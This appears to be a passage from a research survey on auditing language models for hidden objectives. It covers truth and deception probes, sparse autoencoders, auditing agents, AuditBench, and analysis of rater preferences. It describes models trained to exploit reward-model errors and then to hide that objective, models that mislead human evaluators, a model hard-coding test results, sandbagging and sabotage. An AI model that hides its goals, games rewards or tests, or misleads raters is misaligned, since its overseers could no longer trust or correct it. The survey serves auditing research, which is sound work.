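An auditor usually has trusted labels for some subjects and suspects errors in others, so a probe is most useful if it transfers between them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that transfer depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they reversed the answers when a statement contained "not", with AUCs near 0. Testing only on similar statements would not have revealed this problem, which disappeared in the middle layers.

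How well a probe transfers also depends on the type of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth. Probes trained on sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, did not transfer to these. Training on all the types together worked well, so some direction in the activations worked for all of them. Transfer between sycophancy and the other types was better in base models than in chat models, which suggests that chat training moves sycophancy away from the model's general representation of truth. Human ratings can reward sycophancy, so a probe trained on plain facts may be least reliable for the kind of error an auditor of raters is looking for.

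*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports a partial remedy, which is to restrict a probe to a few of the main directions in which the model's activations vary. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes restricted to the right directions did nearly as well on new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. When a language model chose the directions from the examples that activated each one most and least, the probes closed 78% of the gap on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on a dataset about models that deliberately underperform.

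### Planted quirks and errors learned from people

The name in the prompt clearly signals Bob's errors, and researchers chose the rule behind them. Errors that a model learns from human ratings may be harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied models trained to win human approval on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. The training raised approval but barely improved correctness. In one reading-comprehension experiment, evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before the training and 70.2% afterwards.

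The researchers then tried a probe modelled on one that had detected a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. The probe was nearly perfect on the sleeper agent but did little better than chance on the models trained with human feedback, even after they tried many settings and kept the best result.

This is a warning against relying on planted cases, but it doesn't show that a truth probe would fail. The original probe was a general detector of bad behaviour. It learned from examples such as a model answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, not from correct and incorrect answers to the questions at hand. Johnston and colleagues tried a similar detector, trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, on quirky versions of Mistral 7B. Its average AUC was only 0.64, so detectors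 of this type can also do poorly on planted errors.

The errors in Wen and colleagues' models may not have been typical of human feedback either. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models for the reading questions were never given the stories the questions were about. The model in training was given such short excerpts that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them. A probe cannot find the correct answer in a model's activations if the model was not given the relevant passage.

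When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the three experiments, used no human evaluators, and did not retest the probe. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design, because human judges often work under similar limits.

A better test would train a model on natural feedback, such as people's preferences between answers, with nothing in the prompt to show which labels are unreliable, as Mallen and Belrose suggest. Researchers would then use probes to look for outputs that reproduce the raters' errors. They would also need trusted labels for the questions the raters got wrong. Datasets with planted errors already have correct labels because their designers wrote the rules that produce the errors.

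## An audit of a model trained to exploit its reward model's errors

A probe can help an auditor who already suspects certain answers, but auditors often don't know what to suspect. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Because the reward model is the supervisor, this experiment comes closer than most to an audit for a supervisor's errors.

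### Teaching a model what reward models like

The audited model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, and its training started from an invented list of 52 reward model errors. According to the list, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense, and mark down health answers that tell the user to see a doctor. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with the open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the result.

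The model first learned about the reward model's errors from synthetic documents that presented them as research findings. It learned this information as it would any other facts, without receiving rewards.

The researchers then trained the model to act on those facts. Marks and colleagues used example answers followed by reinforcement learning. In the replication, the model wrote six answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward was the number of listed errors it exploited, as counted by another language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, then made the two highest-reward answers more likely relative to the two lowest. The reward did not depend on whether an answer was correct or useful, whereas the supervisor of the medical pairs gets nine labels in ten right.

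Finally, the researchers taught the model to hide its objective. They had Claude try to get the model to reveal it, and trained the model to prefer answers that revealed nothing. This was consistent with the list, which included the claim that reward models give extremely low scores for admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour.

### Generalization to held-out errors

In the replication, researchers held out five errors from the second stage by removing every example in which the model exploited, or could have exploited, one of them. The model had still read about all five. The researchers then wrote 100 prompts for each held-out error and for five of the trained ones, and a language model judged whether the answers exploited the error.

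DPO increased exploitation of both the trained and the held-out errors. Ordinary fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers increased exploitation of the trained errors but reduced exploitation of the held-out ones. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some answers that could have exploited a held-out error but didn't, and that fine-tuning taught the model to imitate them.

This model seems to have learned to do whatever it predicts reward models will score highly, since a set of separate habits would not explain why it exploits the held-out errors. That makes it more like Christiano and colleagues' human simulator than a network with one narrow rule about length.

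In a harder test, a news article described a new preference and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The gap between how often the original model followed preferences attributed to reward models and how often it followed those attributed to others grew by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama model's gap grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped, so its objective may be less general.

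### The four teams

Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to expose the objective. Because all three had both kinds of access, their success doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

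### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in a token's list of activations rarely corresponds to a single concept, because a language model represents more concepts than the list has entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For activations $h$, it computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, which ReLU keeps from falling below zero, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimize

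$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\alpha\sum_i z_i$$

The first term makes the rebuilt activations $\hat h$ match the originals. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which leaves only a few active, as *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) explains.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations exactly by using the first direction at strength 1.2 and the second at 1.6, for a total strength of 2.8. It can also use the third direction alone at strength 2. The penalty is lower for the single feature, which is the better description if the third direction stands for a concept of its own. The directions must have a fixed length, or training could lower the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.

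This training doesn't name the features, so researchers read the texts on which each feature is most active and write a description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that interpreting features this way can be difficult and that SAEs fail to cover some concepts.

### Feature 30277

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues applied an existing SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to their replica. They recorded each feature's activation at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, summed it over every prompt in their DPO data, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

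One of these features, number 30277, was active when the model exploited an error in a conversation. It responded when the model added a country's population in brackets, used unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged the user to vote. These habits have little in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly. The feature was also active on passages in the documents that described the errors or mentioned the study that had supposedly found them.

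An auditor might not have understood the feature so easily. In the original Llama model, it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also to text about machine learning. The researchers already knew the 52 errors and found the feature using prompts from their own training data. They ran no blind audit, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the errors. They report only where the feature is active and don't say whether removing it stops the behaviour.

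### What interpretability added

Questioning the original model revealed a little about the errors. When the model wrote the user's next message instead of the assistant's, 1.2% of the messages contained information about them. When it continued a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely, 11.4% of the continuations did. Both methods worked on the replica before it learned concealment but almost never worked afterwards.

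Searching the training data was much more direct, because the documents described the errors and attributed them to reward models. The interpretability tools also depended on these documents. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the earlier tools worked by helping auditors trace odd behaviour back to the training data, and the SAE that Marks and colleagues used was trained on the synthetic documents. Human ratings contain no such descriptions, so searching the medical supervisor's labels would turn up pairs of answers but no statement that longer answers are rated higher.

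Later work removed this advantage. A natural language autoencoder uses one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this tool to AI agents auditing the model from the original game. Agents with the tool found the root cause more often than agents without it, and could find it even when neither they nor the tool had access to the training data behind the problem.

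The descriptions sometimes include false details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the describing model can also draw conclusions that go beyond the activation, so it might guess a plausible objective from a few odd habits. Developers still use the tool despite these problems. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the tool found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned.

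### Auditing agents

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language-model agent that played the same game repeatedly, using conversation, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was fixating on early guesses, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. However, the researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new model.

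Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended the test to 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right, which is a lenient standard.

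| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how an answer begins, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
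| Shifting the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model write outside its usual role and don't examine its internals. The helper model supplies the variety that the agent didn't produce by itself.

Success depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with weaker concealment training, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations with stronger concealment training. For the second group, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary conversation. Text completion found over 80% of the behaviours learned from documents, which implies that it found only about 31% of those learned from conversations. A supervisor's labels resemble the conversations more than the documents, as they did in the audits based on weight changes.

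The five tools that use a model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger concealment training. SAEs helped little overall but were useful in one case. The agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary conversation, in 8 when SAE features about AI governance guided its questions, and in 15 using text completion with a helper model.

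The agents sometimes guessed wrong even when they had useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE identified features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained one small set of added weights that made each copy describe its own behaviour. With this tool, AuditBench's agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool in their comparison. AuditBench reports 58.0% for text completion, only about one point lower.

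The added weights led the replica of the original audited model to admit 16 of the 52 errors, instead of 2. It never described itself as trying to please a reward model. An auditor could therefore list its bad behaviors without learning that they had a common source or being able to predict the next one.

### Finding out what raters reward

Auditors can also look for a supervisor's habits in the ratings. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train an SAE on the differences instead of on a model's activations. The SAE has 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the two answers differ. The researchers keep the description only if it also fits held-out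 pairs.

Next, they estimate whether raters reward each feature:

$$\Pr(\text{first answer wins})=\sigma(a+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the raters' choices between answers of similar length. The table gives some of the results as changes in an answer's chance of being chosen.

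| Source of the ratings | Feature of the answer | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

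Movva and colleagues had not specified any of these in advance. In a set of 5,000 pairs for which raters had explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features predicted raters' choices less well than a full reward model did, with an average AUC of 0.672 against 0.766.

Raters probably disliked answers about sustainability because the subject was mostly irrelevant to the prompts, not because they objected to it. A reward model could apply the same penalty where sustainability does matter. In the LMArena data, the researchers found that many of the rejected refusals were correct responses to harmful requests. They flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. It scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9% for the original,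 where chance is 25%, and its other abilities did not measurably suffer. This is better evidence than the feature's description alone, because it shows that those labels affected what the model learned.

The medical supervisor's rule could escape this method. The optional control for length would hide it. Without that control, length would still predict the choices only weakly across all 10,000 pairs, because the rule applies only to medical questions. An auditor could find the rule by analysing each subject separately. The researchers also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, because their representation of an answer's meaning probably doesn't capture whether the answer is correct. This would exclude many medical questions.

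An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), prompts a language model to write principles that explain a set of preferences. Movva and colleagues' method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) examine the trained reward model instead of the ratings, using a language model to propose and refine possible errors. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured answers with redundant spacing or invented content. Their method can show that a reward model has an error, and the analysis of ratings can suggest where the error came from. An auditor could then use the description of the error to build the validation set that influence functions need.

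### What remains artificial

Marks and colleagues chose errors that are easy to recognize once someone notices them, such as chocolate in a salad dressing. The errors of real reward models are harder to tell from good judgement. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found that they still had problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. A preference for length is harder to notice because a long answer is often better than a short one. Marks and colleagues also wrote their errors down before training, which gave the model a common explanation for them and gave the auditors documents to find. People's ratings, by contrast, may teach a model many loosely related habits with no single objective behind them.

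The teams also knew there was something to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models among the five in a blind test. One person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not learned to hide, and five models are too few to estimate how often an audit would flag a harmless model.

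Planted behaviours can also be weaker than their descriptions suggest. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the one used for the main results. Only seven showed their documented behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests and clearly more often than the original model. An audit of any of the other six might fail because the behaviour is too rare to find.

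Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. They collected unexpected responses from ordinary models and changed the prompts to find out what caused them. Agents then predicted whether a particular prompt change would alter the behaviour. Agents with an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or a similar tool did no better than agents that only read the conversation. The tools' outputs usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

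Most of these behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the researchers think more sophisticated ones may have clearer internal representations. But a rater's preference for long answers is also simple, and an auditor would need to know whether length caused the model's choice.
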